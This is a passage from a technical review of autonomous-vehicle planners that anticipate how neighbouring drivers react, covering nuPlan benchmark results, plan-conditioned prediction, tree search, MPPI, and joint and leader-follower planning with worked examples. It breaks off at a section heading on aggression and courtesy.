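Their planner, PDM-Closed, assumes that every neighbour will keep its current speed and direction. It generates 15 candidate trajectories by running the Intelligent Driver Model at five target speeds and three positions in the lane. It then simulates each candidate for 4 seconds and scores it for progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. The vehicle follows the best candidate, or makes an emergency stop if that candidate would lead to a collision within 2 seconds.

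nuPlan gives each drive a score from 0 to 100, and a serious failure such as an at-fault collision usually reduces it to zero. Over 1,118 scenes, PDM-Closed averaged 93 when the neighbours replayed their recorded motion and 92 when they could react. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72. A version of PDM-Closed with a learned component for the later part of the trajectory won the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

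When Dauner and colleagues removed the forecasts, the planner's score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 86. The simplest possible forecast had therefore added 6 points. All the planner's remaining faults together accounted for the 8 points between 92 and the maximum of 100, so even a perfect model of the neighbours' reactions could not have added more than that.

That is not strong evidence against modelling reactions, because a planner can gain little from doing so on nuPlan. In the benchmark's non-reactive mode, neighbours repeat their recorded motion, so it is exactly independent of the subject vehicle's plan by construction. A planner that expects a driver to make room will be wrong unless the recorded driver happened to do so. Yadav and Meisen point out that this traffic encourages a vehicle to wait passively for a gap that is guaranteed to appear.

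In the reactive mode, the Intelligent Driver Model controls the other vehicles, which stay on the centre line of their lanes and respond only to the vehicle ahead. A vehicle can therefore open a gap by cutting in, which makes the car behind brake, but not by edging towards the lane. Dauner and colleagues consider replayed neighbours excessively aggressive and the rule-based ones unrealistically passive.

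PDM-Closed also never changes lanes, which is one of the main manoeuvres that depend on other drivers. It still scores 92, so the benchmark contains few situations in which anticipating other drivers' reactions would improve a planner's score.

The recorded human trajectories can be used to check how realistic the reactive mode is. When the simulated vehicle followed the human's trajectory, it scored 94 among replayed neighbours but only 80 among the reactive mode's rule-based ones. The simulator's steering controller lowers both scores somewhat, but the 14-point difference comes from the change in traffic.

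Learned planners show a similar drop. *CaRL* (2025) reports that the learned Diffusion Planner scored 90 with replayed traffic and 83 with rule-based traffic, while PDM-Closed stayed above 92 in both. Harder scenes don't remove the problem if the neighbours stay the same. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) tested planners on interPlan, a set of 335 altered scenes, but used the reactive mode there too, while noting that its rule-based neighbours can behave unnaturally.

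### Tests with more realistic neighbours

In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the rule-based neighbours with ones controlled by a network trained on recorded traffic. These neighbours can nudge around the subject vehicle, yield at a junction and cut in. The researchers tested the same planners with both rule-based and learned neighbours, on randomly chosen scenes and on a set of hard, unusual ones.

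| Driving score | Random scenes, rule-based traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, rule-based traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human trajectory | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |

On the random scenes, PDM-Closed lost 1 point and remained the best planner. On the hard scenes, it lost almost 8 points and scored below both learned planners. A stricter test requires a reasonable result on every main criterion at once. PDM-Closed passed it in only 47% of the hard scenes, compared with 67% for PlanTF.

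Constant-speed forecasts work less well on hard scenes with realistic neighbours than the original nuPlan result suggested. But the comparison doesn't show that anticipating reactions is the reason. PDM-Closed differs from the learned planners in almost every respect, including that it can't change lanes. The learned planners also trained on recorded driving, and the new neighbours resemble recorded drivers more closely, so some of the learned planners' improvement may come from familiarity.

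The traffic is also only partly reactive. To save computation, Peng and colleagues let the network control only the neighbours most likely to interact with the subject vehicle, judged by distance, speed and direction. The others replay their recorded motion. This helps explain why the human trajectory gained 18 points on the random scenes, since much of the surrounding traffic moved as it had in reality.

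Yadav and Meisen instead trained their driving program among a mixture of reacting and replayed neighbours, which reduced collisions by up to 27.0% on nuScenes and 79.5% at dense intersections in another dataset, compared with training on recordings alone. However, the programs trained on recordings had no practice in recovering from their own errors, and the final tests used replayed traffic to keep the comparison reproducible. The reductions are therefore better evidence for the value of practice than for the value of anticipating reactions.

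### Removing only the link between plan and traffic

In *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, Wang (2026) tested how much the link between plan and prediction matters by removing only that link and keeping the planner and the forecasts the same. The test used recorded scenes from Argoverse 2, the successor to Argoverse.

Wang started with a network that predicts six possible futures for a whole scene. Each future pairs one trajectory for the subject vehicle with one set of trajectories for everyone else. For example, the subject vehicle might go before the cross traffic in one future and wait for it in another. Five of the futures are learned, and the sixth is a constant-speed forecast that Wang left unchanged.

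The altered forecast pairs each of the five learned trajectories of the subject vehicle with each of the five learned traffic futures, which gives 25 combinations. If $p_i$ is the original probability of future $i$ and $L$ is the total for the five, the combination of subject trajectory $i$ with traffic future $j$ has the probability

$$q_{ij}=\frac{p_i\,p_j}{L}.$$

Summing these over $j$ gives $p_i$ again, and summing over $i$ gives $p_j$. The forecast for each vehicle on its own is therefore unchanged, and so is every accuracy score that judges vehicles separately. The only information lost is which traffic future goes with which plan.

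The planner compares each candidate plan $c$ with the predicted trajectories $x_m$ of the subject vehicle, and gives more weight to futures in which the two are close:

$$w_m(c)\ \propto\ p_m\,e^{-d(c,x_m)/\tau}.$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between the trajectories, and $\tau$ sets how strongly a mismatch counts. Suppose there are two equally likely learned futures, "we go, they yield" and "we wait, they go". The candidate plan matches the first exactly and is 4 metres from the second on average. The planner gives the traffic yielding a weight of 73% with $\tau=4$ metres and 98% with $\tau=1$ metre. With the altered forecast, the weight is 50% whatever the plan, as in non-interactive prediction.

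Wang trained 12 versions of the network, six on 1,000 scenes and six on 5,000, and ran the planner on 1,400 other scenes. The recordings don't include a destination, so the planner chose the best plan separately for each possible route, making 43,968 choices in all. With $\tau=4$, removing the pairing changed 3.0% of the choices. With $\tau=1$, it changed the relative costs of the candidate plans on 87.9% of the routes, the order of at least two plans on 26.5%, and the choice on 8.1%.

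Most of the time, then, the cost estimates were wrong or at least different, but the same plan still came out best. The percentages aren't estimates for ordinary driving. Wang deliberately chose many scenes with converging paths, which would tend to raise them. The network was small and its six futures were often nearly alike, which would tend to lower them, because pairing a plan with one future or a similar one makes little difference.

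Wang also compared each chosen plan with the recorded traffic to check whether the changed choices were better or worse. The comparison used regret, which is the cost of the chosen plan minus the lowest cost available on the same route. With $\tau=4$, removing the pairing reduced the average regret by 0.026 for the networks trained on 1,000 scenes and 0.118 for those trained on 5,000, on a scale where a collision has a cost of 100. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. With $\tau=1$, the reductions were 0.336 and 0.870, which suggests the planner did better without the pairing.

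This odd result probably arises because, with the pairing, a small $\tau$ makes the planner rely on fewer futures, about 2.5 on average compared with 4.7 without it, so the planner is more often unprepared for what happens. When Wang increased $\tau$ for the original forecast until both forecasts spread their weight to about the same extent, most of the difference disappeared. Removing the pairing then increased the regret by 0.112 for one group of networks and reduced it by 0.047 for the other, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

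The study doesn't show any benefit from the pairing, but its outcome test could hardly have detected one, because vehicles in recorded traffic can't react to the plan. In one of Wang's examples, the planner chose to accelerate at 2 m/s² with the pairing and at 1 m/s² without it. The gentler plan had the lower cost against the recorded traffic, 0.92 compared with 1.30. The recording can't show whether a real driver would have eased off in response to the stronger acceleration.

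The pairing is also an observational prediction, so it can make the planner overestimate the vehicle's influence on its neighbours. In some cases where the pairing changed the planner's choice, the original choice may have been better.

### A comparison in which neighbours can react

In *A Cooperation-Aware Lane Change Method for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested a planner among simulated neighbours that respond to it. The planner considers nine options, which combine moving left, moving right or staying in lane with accelerating, slowing down or keeping speed. For each option, a network predicts step by step how the neighbours will move as the subject vehicle carries it out. The planner picks the option with the lowest penalty, which includes the neighbours' loss of speed as well as the subject vehicle's.

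Sheng and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a three-lane motorway with varying traffic density. They report that their method increased the subject vehicle's mean speed by 14.8% and the other vehicles' mean speed by 2.6% compared with methods that don't predict interactions.

| | Rule-based driver | Same planner, constant-speed forecasts | Planner with predicted reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject vehicle | 13.95 | 14.85 | 16.01 |
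| Other vehicles | 14.19 | 14.31 | 14.56 |

The gains of 14.8% and 2.6% are relative to the rule-based driver, which does no forecasting and uses different rules for choosing a lane. Relative to the same planner using constant-speed forecasts, the gains are 7.8% and 1.7%. These are better estimates of what the interactive forecasts contributed, but they may still overstate the value of anticipating reactions to the subject vehicle's plan, because the network also predicts how neighbours respond to one another, which a constant-speed forecast leaves out. A fairer control would have used the same network with the subject vehicle's plan withheld.

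The planners differed most in scenes where the subject vehicle needed another driver to make room. In one, a stationary obstacle blocked the subject vehicle's lane and the gaps in the next lane were too short to merge into. The planner with constant-speed forecasts slowed down behind the obstacle. The interactive planner predicted that the driver behind would slow down, and it completed the lane change after about 8 seconds.

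In another scene, it moved into a faster lane although it estimated that staying was safer. The safety cost was 750 for moving and 0 for staying, but moving reduced the cost of lost speed from 3,600 to 1,633. The speed gain therefore depends partly on how the cost function weights safety. The averages over 100 simulations don't include collision rates, so they don't show whether the extra speed made collisions more likely.

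The simulation also made cooperation easy. Its drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model, so a car behind would brake for a vehicle that had moved in front of it, whereas real drivers sometimes close the gap. The subject vehicle observed everyone's motion without error or delay.

With these reservations, Sheng's and Wang's results are compatible. Wang's planner gained nothing measurable from modelling the link between plan and traffic because the traffic could not respond, and in most scenes the best plan was the same with or without that link. Sheng's planner drove faster because its neighbours could respond and some of the traffic was dense enough that they had to. Accounting for reactions also helped in the tight merges that Börve and colleagues simulated.

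### How averages hide large effects

If a planner's influence matters in a fraction $f$ of scenes, the average benefit of modelling it is

$$\Delta = f\,\Delta_{\text{interactive}}+(1-f)\,\Delta_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 scenes, and in 20 of them the vehicle can proceed only if someone makes room. A planner that ignores reactions averages 20 points in those scenes and 95 in the rest, for an overall average of 93.5. A planner that anticipates reactions averages 90 and 95, for an overall average of 94.9. The overall averages differ by only 1.4 points, although the first planner scores 70 points lower in the scenes where it needs others to make room.

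A small loss in ordinary scenes can even reverse the ranking. If the second planner's more complicated forecasts lower its score by 1.5 points in each of these scenes, its average falls to 93.4 and it appears slightly worse overall.

The real results are uneven in this way. In Wang's test with $\tau=1$, 87.6% of the differences in regret were exactly zero, and removing the pairing changed whether the chosen plan overlapped a recorded road user on only 723 of the 43,968 routes. More realistic traffic lowered PDM-Closed's score by 1 point on random scenes and 8 on hard ones. The Waymo network's improvement of 0.344 metres is an average over every pair of vehicles, most of which have little influence on each other. If one pair in 20 accounted for all of it, the improvement for those pairs would average almost 7 metres.

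Measuring influence in metres can also hide it. Tolstaya and colleagues found that knowing the other vehicle's future generally helped most for pairs with high scores, but less for those with the very highest. Many of these were close together and almost stationary, so even a strong reaction moved a car only a short way. In a slow queue, a driver who lets someone in may give up a few metres, which hardly affects the average error but determines whether the other car can merge.

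Reporting interactive scenes separately avoids much of this, if researchers choose the scenes without looking at the outcome. Wang selected scenes using only the motion observed before the forecast, and the Waymo score also uses no future information. But a score based on human driving can miss some of the scenes that matter most. If drivers at the end of a busy ramp usually wait, the network will give merging a low probability, so even a strong reaction to a merge will add little to the score.

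## Planning for neighbours that react without communicating

When a vehicle can proceed only if someone makes room, its planner needs a reaction function. Without radio, the planner has to assume how the other driver decides. This assumption can change the plan greatly. In the arrival-time example, changing only this assumption raised the subject vehicle's contribution from 0.21 to 0.75 seconds.

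### Who adapts to whom

Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning Automated Driving Systems*, sort planners by how prediction and planning depend on each other:

- **Human leader:** the system predicts the neighbours, then plans around them. This is the predict-then-plan pipeline.
- **Robot leader:** the system plans first, then predicts how the neighbours will respond.
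- **Co-leader:** each depends on the other, so both sides influence the outcome.
- **Joint:** the system works out everyone's motion in one step. Distelzweig and colleagues describe this as assuming that all vehicles follow one driving objective.

They set apart systems in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving, because nobody can tell in what order such a network predicts and plans.

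The line between robot leader and co-leader is blurry. Some planners predict the reaction to each of several plans before choosing among them. Distelzweig and colleagues count this as two-way interaction, while Mustafa and colleagues object that the vehicle still acts and the others still respond, as in a leader-follower game. The formula supports the objection. With a list $U$ of candidate plans, the planner picks

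$$u^*=\arg\min_{u\in U}\ \sum_y p(y\mid x,do(u))\,J(u,y),$$

which is a leader-follower plan chosen from a finite list, with a predictor standing in for the neighbour's own decision. A planner of this kind can therefore become aggressive in the same way as one that an engineer deliberately built as a leader.

### Searching over candidate plans

The planner generates a set of plans, predicts how the neighbours would react to each, scores each plan using the reactions predicted for it, and chooses the best. Sheng and colleagues' lane-change planner does this with nine options.

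The predictor can be any program that accepts a plan, as in Börve and colleagues' method, but here the planner has to run it once for every plan on its list. The planner can choose only from that list, so a short list may leave out the one merge that would have worked.

*Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* organises the search in stages. Its method, Tree Policy Planning, works as follows:

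1. It samples places and speeds that the subject vehicle could reach by the end of the first stage, some from a fixed set of accelerations and steering values and some along the lanes. It joins each to the present state with a smooth curve and drops the curves that the vehicle can't drive. From the end of each remaining curve it grows further curves for the next stage. The result is the trajectory tree.
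2. For each route through the trajectory tree, a neural network predicts several futures for the whole scene in the first stage, then several continuations of each. This is the scenario tree.
3. It calculates a cost for each pairing of a trajectory segment with a predicted future.
4. It works backwards from the last stage to find the best segment to drive in each situation that might arise.

Step 4 uses dynamic programming. If $r$ is the current segment, $e$ is what the neighbours are doing, and $r'$ and $e'$ are their successors in the next stage, the expected cost from here on is, in slightly simplified form,

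$$V(r,e)=L(r,e)+\min_{r'}\sum_{e'}P(e'\mid e,r')\,V(r',e').$$

An invented example shows why the order matters. The subject vehicle is trying to move into the next lane. In the first stage, it can edge over at a cost of 1 or stay centred at a cost of 0. The neighbour slows down 60% of the time if the vehicle edges over and 20% of the time if it doesn't. In the second stage, merging costs 2 if the neighbour has slowed down and 60 if it hasn't, while dropping in behind the neighbour costs 10 either way.

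The planner works backwards from the second stage, where the lowest cost is 2 if the neighbour has eased off and 10 otherwise. Edging over therefore has an expected cost of $1+0.6\times2+0.4\times10=6.2$, and staying centred has an expected cost of $0.2\times2+0.8\times10=8.4$. The planner edges over, then merges if the neighbour eases off and drops back if it doesn't.

A planner that must commit to one trajectory for both stages can get no lower than 10, which it reaches by staying centred and dropping back. A planner that can wait and see, but uses a non-interactive forecast, assumes the neighbour has a 30% chance of easing off whatever the planner does. It estimates 8.6 for edging over and 7.6 for staying centred, so it stays centred, and it actually averages 8.4. In this example, being able to decide later therefore lowers the average by 1.6, and knowing that edging over changes the neighbour's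 chance of easing off lowers it by another 2.2.

The trees grow quickly with each added stage. In the published tests, the scenario tree had two stages with four branches at each, giving 16 complete futures. If the trajectory tree also branched four ways, there would be 16 complete plans, each with its own 16 futures, or 256 combinations. A third stage would make it 4,096 and a fourth 65,536. Plans with a common beginning can share the predictions for it, but this doesn't help in the last stage, where most of the combinations are.

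Prediction takes almost all the computing time. Growing the trajectory tree took 30 milliseconds, and the dynamic programming took 11 milliseconds. Three networks took between 0.15 and 5 seconds to predict with the plan as an input, and between 0.04 and 0.15 seconds without it. The code was unoptimised, and the slowest network redrew an image of the scene for every branch, so engineers could cut these times considerably, though they could not easily avoid the extra predictions.

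The researchers tested the method on 100 recorded city scenes. A learned traffic model drove the neighbours, and the researchers added extra vehicles near the subject vehicle to provoke interactions. With the simplest of the three networks, the subject vehicle was in collision 0.46% of the time, compared with 0.80% for a planner that chose one trajectory to suit all the predicted futures and 1.23% for one that considered only the most likely future. All three planners used plan-conditioned predictions, so the difference comes from the method's ability to decide later.

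Leaving the plan out of the predictions had a less consistent effect. It raised the collision figure from 0.46% to 0.53% with one network and from 0.97% to 1.30% with another, but lowered it from 1.00% to 0.63% with a third. With the third network, the plan-conditioned version also travelled farther, which suggests that it took more risks and sometimes collided as a result.

The training may have encouraged this. The researchers randomly disturbed the recorded trajectories to train the networks on plans that no driver had followed. They had no recording of how the neighbours would have reacted, so they kept the neighbours' original motion as the training target and added a penalty for predicted collisions with the plan. This penalty trains the networks to predict that neighbours will keep out of the way, without any evidence that real drivers would.

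Deciding later also depends on forecasts that don't change erratically. One version of a prediction network drew part of its forecast at random in each planning cycle. With that version, Tree Policy Planning was in collision 3.92% of the time, compared with 1.40% and 1.04% for the two simpler planners. The researchers suspect that successive forecasts contradicted each other, which most hurts a planner that builds its plan around what it expects to see next.

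### One prediction per intention

Much of this computing would be unnecessary if neighbours reacted in nearly the same way to similar plans. A driver who sees a car changing lanes probably doesn't care whether it crosses the line 20 centimetres earlier. INTERACT, the planner Distelzweig and colleagues built on this idea, predicts the neighbours' reactions once for each intention and then adjusts the plan without predicting again.

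The planner generates candidate plans by combining the current and neighbouring lanes with five target speeds and with earlier and later points for changing lanes. It picks the five 4-second candidates that differ most from each other, called anchors, and the network predicts how the neighbours would react to each one. A random search then improves each anchor, using the prediction made for that anchor. In each of ten rounds, the search tries 24 variations of the anchor's steering and acceleration, keeps the best six, and centres the next round on them. Across all five anchors, it scores 1,200 plans using five conditioned predictions.

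The refined plan must stay close enough to its anchor for the prediction to remain valid. The search therefore maximises

$$S(\tau,\hat Y_i)-\lambda\,\bar d(\tau,\tau_i),$$

where $S$ is the driving score of plan $\tau$ against the predicted reaction $\hat Y_i$, $\bar d$ is the average distance between the plan and its anchor $\tau_i$, and $\lambda$ is normally 0.1. Engineers call such a limit a trust region.

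When Distelzweig and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero on a set of hard nuPlan scenes, progress rose by 4.0 points but the score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3. The search had found plans that looked good only because the neighbours were still reacting to the anchor. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the vehicle made less progress and was no safer.

They also ran the control that Sheng's comparison lacked, replacing only the planner's conditioned forecast with an unconditioned learned one.

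| Driving score | Hard nuPlan scenes | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast conditioned on the anchor | 85.35 | 89.07 |
| Learned forecast without the plan | 85.49 | 84.71 |
| Constant-speed forecast | 84.11 | 85.28 |

Conditioning the predictions on the vehicle's plan made no difference on the hard scenes, but it raised the score by 4.4 points in the lane changes, mainly because the vehicle made more progress. This is some of the clearest evidence that the link between plan and prediction itself improves driving, and lane changes are where one would expect the gain. But there were only 30 lane-change scenes, and the neighbours were nuPlan's rule-based drivers.

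A planning cycle takes roughly a quarter of a second if the computer processes all five anchors in parallel. Prediction takes up most of this time, with ten steps of 17 milliseconds each.

The method will probably fail where a small change in the plan causes a large change in the neighbours' reaction. At a narrow passage, arriving half a second sooner can decide who goes first. Two plans a few metres apart may then lead to different outcomes, even though they are close by the trust region's measure. The safeguard is also lost when an anchor leads to a predicted collision, because INTERACT then sets $\lambda$ to zero so that the search can move away from that anchor. The new plan may be well outside the range where the prediction holds.

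### Sampling many plans and averaging them

Mustafa and colleagues use model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which keeps no fixed list of manoeuvres. At each step it takes the previous plan, adds random disturbances to the steering and acceleration to make a large number of variants, and works out the cost $S_i$ of each. The new plan is a weighted average of all of them, with weights

$$w_i\ \propto\ e^{-(S_i-S_{\min})/\beta}.$$

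If three variants have costs of 10, 12 and 20 and $\beta$ is 2, their weights are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The vehicle applies the first control from the weighted average and then repeats the process.

The planner groups similar variants and runs the network on only one representative from each group. Like INTERACT, it assumes that similar plans get similar reactions. For each representative, the network generates several possible reactions with different probabilities. A variant's cost includes its estimated probability of collision, plus a large penalty if that probability exceeds a threshold.

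This cost tends to make the vehicle probe. If it hangs back, the network may predict that the driver behind could either yield or carry on, and the uncertainty makes a merge look risky. If it moves assertively towards the lane, the predictions may concentrate on yielding, which lowers the estimated risk. The vehicle therefore needs no added reward for finding out what the other driver intends. However, each variant is a fixed sequence of controls, so the planner can use what it finds out only when it replans. Tree Policy Planning, by contrast, includes the later choice in its calculation.

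Mustafa and colleagues compared the full method with four reduced versions in three nuPlan scenarios, using simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

| Version | Lane merges completed | Ramp collisions | Left-turn collisions | Left-turn deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Plan not used in prediction | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Prediction uses only the previous plan | 56.3% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
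| Only the likeliest reaction to each plan | 62.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Reaction probabilities fixed over time | 56.3% | 15% | 10% | 30% |

A planner that models neighbours' reactions but keeps only the most likely one can be more dangerous than a planner that models none. In the ramp column, three versions that took some account of the vehicle's influence all collided more often than the version that ignored it. Mustafa and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because these versions expected the approaching driver to yield and some drivers didn't.

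The paper reports only 20 runs for each scenario, and no collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 14%. The lane-merge rates are all multiples of one sixteenth, so they can't be simple shares of 20 runs. The ordering of the versions is plausible, but the percentages could easily change with more runs.

### One objective for everyone

A joint planner does not use a separate reaction function. The subject vehicle follows its own part of the joint plan and uses the other parts to predict its neighbours' motion.

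Naumann and Stiller (2017), in *Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, write the shared cost as

$$G=\sum_i\Big(G_{i,0}+\sum_j G_{i,j}\Big),$$

where $G_{i,0}$ covers vehicle $i$'s own comfort and progress, and $G_{i,j}$ covers its relation to vehicle $j$. The second part includes the time between one vehicle leaving the spot where their paths cross and the other reaching it, which starts to count as uncomfortable at around 2 seconds. If vehicle $i$ has the right of way, the planner counts its discomfort several times over, so making it brake is expensive but still possible when the alternative is a crash.

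Their program keeps each vehicle on a fixed path, generates random speed profiles, and evaluates every combination. With 100 profiles per vehicle, it would evaluate 10,000 combinations for two vehicles and a million for three. In a simulated road narrowing without signs, the best-scoring combination let the vehicle closer to the narrowing through first, and adding a priority sign could reverse the order. They accept a plan only if the vehicle has a safe way out if the other driver doesn't cooperate.

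Burger solves the joint problem without sampling. The difficulty is that two vehicles avoid a collision if one is ahead of, behind, to the left of or to the right of the other, and ordinary optimisers handle "or" badly. Burger gives each of the four possibilities a variable $\delta$ that can only be 0 or 1. The condition for vehicle $n$ to be behind vehicle $m$ becomes

$$p_n\le p_m-l+(1-\delta_1)M,$$

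with $p$ for position along the road, $l$ for the minimum distance and $M$ for a very large number. If $\delta_1=1$, vehicle $n$ really must stay behind. If $\delta_1=0$, the large number makes the condition true wherever the vehicles are. Requiring $\delta_1+\delta_2+\delta_3+\delta_4\ge1$ at every moment means that at least one of the four must hold.

This makes the task a mixed-integer quadratic program, for which solvers can guarantee the best solution overall. The manoeuvres don't need to be listed in advance, because the problem already includes every combination of ahead, behind, left and right. The guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats vehicles as points on a nearly straight road. Three vehicles over 40 time steps need 480 of these variables and ten vehicles would need 7,200. In the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

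The overtaking test shows the benefit of the guarantee. On a two-lane rural road, a car with a desired speed of 25 m/s comes up behind one doing 15 m/s while another car approaches from the opposite direction. When each car plans for itself, the fast one brakes hard and waits. When the cars plan in order of priority, the last one has to make all the adjustments. In the joint solution, the slow car and the oncoming car each move over a little, the fast car drives between them, and all three stay close to their desired speeds.

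Burger uses squared costs partly for fairness. If the planner minimised total travel time instead, it could make one vehicle wait 100 seconds at an intersection so that 101 others each save one second.

*Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kurzer, Engelhorn and Zöllner, 2018) uses the kind of search that the Go program AlphaGo made famous. The planner repeatedly follows the most promising sequence of moves found so far, tries a new move at the end, simulates the rest of the drive, and uses the result to update its estimate of how good each of these moves is. A move is a change of speed combined with a sideways shift, and all vehicles move at once. Because there are infinitely many possible moves, the planner starts with a few and adds more in situations the search reaches often.

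Each vehicle in the search maximises

$$r_i+\lambda_i\sum_{j\ne i}r_j,$$

its own reward plus a share of everyone else's. The cooperation factor $\lambda_i$ runs from 0 for an egoist to 1 for a driver who cares as much about the others.

Kurzer and colleagues tried this in two simulated scenes. In one, parked cars left room for two vehicles to pass only if one of them moved to the side. In the other, a car had to merge around an obstacle. When the planner assumed that the other cars would hold their speed, the merging car nearly came to a stop. When it assumed that they would cooperate, one car sped up slightly, another slowed down slightly, and the merging car hardly had to brake. The researchers compared speed curves but did not measure how often the method succeeds or show what happens when the planner expects cooperation and the other cars don't cooperate.

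### When the neighbour doesn't share the objective

The main objection to joint planning, which Burger raises, is that it implies other drivers care as much about the automated vehicle reaching its goal as about reaching their own.

Whether a neighbour makes room depends on its cooperation factor, the weight it gives to the subject vehicle's benefit. Suppose that letting the subject vehicle in leaves a neighbour 4 units worse off and the subject vehicle 10 units better off. A neighbour with a factor of 0.5 values that benefit at 5 and makes room, while one with a factor of 0.3 values it at 3 and doesn't. The planner can't observe the factor, and if it assumes 0.5 for a driver with 0.3, it will steer towards a gap that doesn't open. Cooperation may also be rare in general. Naumann and Stiller cite a 2004 study of German traffic in which drivers averaged about one cooperative action an hour.

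The joint plan also has the wrong cause for the gap. In the model, the driver behind opens it because this lowers the total cost, but real drivers usually open one because they see the other car approaching.

One remedy is to estimate how cooperative the driver is. Burger runs the joint planner twice, once with equal weights and once with the human driver's costs counted 100 times as heavily, and compares the predictions with how the driver actually moves. The vehicle's own plan is a contingency plan that weights both possibilities by their current probabilities.

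Burger tested this in a merge at 5 m/s, with the planner initially assigning a 70% probability to the driver being cooperative. The simulated driver followed the Intelligent Driver Model rather than the joint cost. In one run, the driver ignored the merging car, which approached the gap, slowed down after the planner detected the refusal, and merged behind. In the other, the driver refused at first but began to make room at the seventh step. The planner detected the change one step later, and the car merged in front. These are two runs with one type of driver, but they show that a joint model can be useful even if the driver doesn't follow it exactly.

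Chen, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, take a different approach. They start from an ordinary forecast made without the plan, which says what each neighbour would probably do anyway. The optimiser may then move the neighbours away from that forecast, at a price:

$$\min\ \ \eta_e\,(\text{subject vehicle's costs})+\eta_o\,(\text{departure from the forecast}+\text{neighbours' acceleration and jerk}).$$

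The neighbours' adjusted trajectories then serve as the plan-conditioned prediction. The neural network runs only once, and the forecast represents the neighbours' own goals.

Like other optimisers that work in small steps, this one needs a separate start for each basic way of getting past the neighbours. Chen and colleagues classify these by whether the subject vehicle moves around each neighbour clockwise, anticlockwise, or neither. Six neighbours allow $3^6=729$ combinations. Most are unrealistic, so the planner samples some trajectories and keeps six of the combinations that occur in them.

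In 50 simulated nuPlan scenes, this joint planner scored 0.86. A search over candidate plans scored 0.71 with conditioned predictions and 0.64 without conditioning. A version of the joint planner that could not adjust the neighbours' predicted motion scored 0.62 and avoided at-fault collisions in 66% of scenes. This last comparison probably overstates the joint planner's advantage. Chen and colleagues suspect that the forecasts for several nearby vehicles often left the restricted planner with no feasible solution, and that it then overreacted.

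They also attribute the few collisions blamed on their planner to other vehicles failing to yield when turning or changing lanes. Those vehicles may have been at fault, but one would also expect such collisions with a planner that is allowed to rely on its neighbours moving out of the way.

Prediction and setup take 0.20 seconds, and solving each of the six combinations takes 0.15 seconds. The total is 0.35 seconds if the hardware can solve the combinations in parallel and 1.1 seconds if it solves them one after another, compared with 0.70 seconds for the search.

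The weakest part is the choice of weights. Suppose a merge needs 12 more metres of space, and each vehicle's cost, before weighting, is the square of the distance it contributes. With equal weights, each vehicle contributes 6 metres. If the subject vehicle's weight $\eta_e$ is three times the neighbour's weight $\eta_o$, the neighbour contributes 9 metres and the subject vehicle 3. The predicted behaviour of a human driver therefore depends on a setting that an engineer chooses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the weights by hand and that nothing in the training makes the adjusted trajectories match real reactions.

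### Planning as the leader

Leader-follower planning drops the shared objective and assumes that the neighbour responds in whatever way is best for itself. Burger builds on 2016 work by Sadigh and colleagues, who treated a human driver and a robot car as a single system in which the planner controls the robot directly and the human indirectly. Their car nudged into the next lane before a lane change and slowed down before intersections, much as people do, without explicit rules for either behaviour.

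The calculation has one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\xi}\ J_L(\xi,\eta^*)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \eta^*=\arg\min_{\eta} J_F(\xi,\eta).$$

Here $J_L$ is the subject vehicle's cost, $J_F$ is the neighbour's, and both vehicles must respect limits such as not colliding. Solving the inner problem from scratch for every trial plan would be slow. Burger replaces it with the conditions that any solution to it must satisfy, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. If $g\le0$ stands for the neighbour's limits, these are

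$$\nabla_{\eta}\big(J_F+\mu^{\top}g\big)=0,\qquad g\le0,\qquad \mu\ge0,\qquad \mu^{\top}g=0.$$

The first condition means that the neighbour can't lower its cost by a small change of motion. Each number in $\mu$ measures how strongly one limit affects the neighbour's choice. The last condition means that this number can be nonzero only when the neighbour is at the limit, for example when the car behind is as close as it may get. The planner adds these equations to its own constraints and solves them all as a single problem.

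The last condition is hard for solvers to handle because it allows two cases that meet at a sharp corner. Burger relaxes it to $\mu^{\top}g\ge-\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$. The neighbour's problem also has several local solutions, so the method simplifies it around a starting guess. That guess determines, for instance, which vehicle goes first, and the planner finds only the best plan of that type. The mixed-integer method avoids this limitation but can't represent a neighbour with a separate objective.

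To test how much control the leader has, Burger gave the automated car the task of slowing a human driver to 5 m/s. Both cars started at 10 m/s in adjacent lanes, with the automated car 10 metres ahead. It moved in front of the human and braked to about 4.4 m/s within 1.2 seconds, by which time the human had slowed to 6.5 m/s. After 6 seconds, both cars were travelling at 5 m/s. The automated car stayed near the middle of the road so that the human couldn't overtake. This blocking came from planning with the human's cost function, not from a programmed rule.

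The demonstration is convincing about the mathematics but much less convincing about how people would react. The planner knew the simulated human's cost function exactly. The model also assumes that the human correctly foresees the automated car's whole trajectory, so the human can respond to braking before it happens. Such a model would fail Tang and colleagues' test. The simulated human lost 3.5 m/s in the first 1.2 seconds, an average of 2.9 m/s². A driver who took half a second to react would have had to brake at an average of 5 m/s² to lose the same speed in that time.

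### Aggression and courtesy

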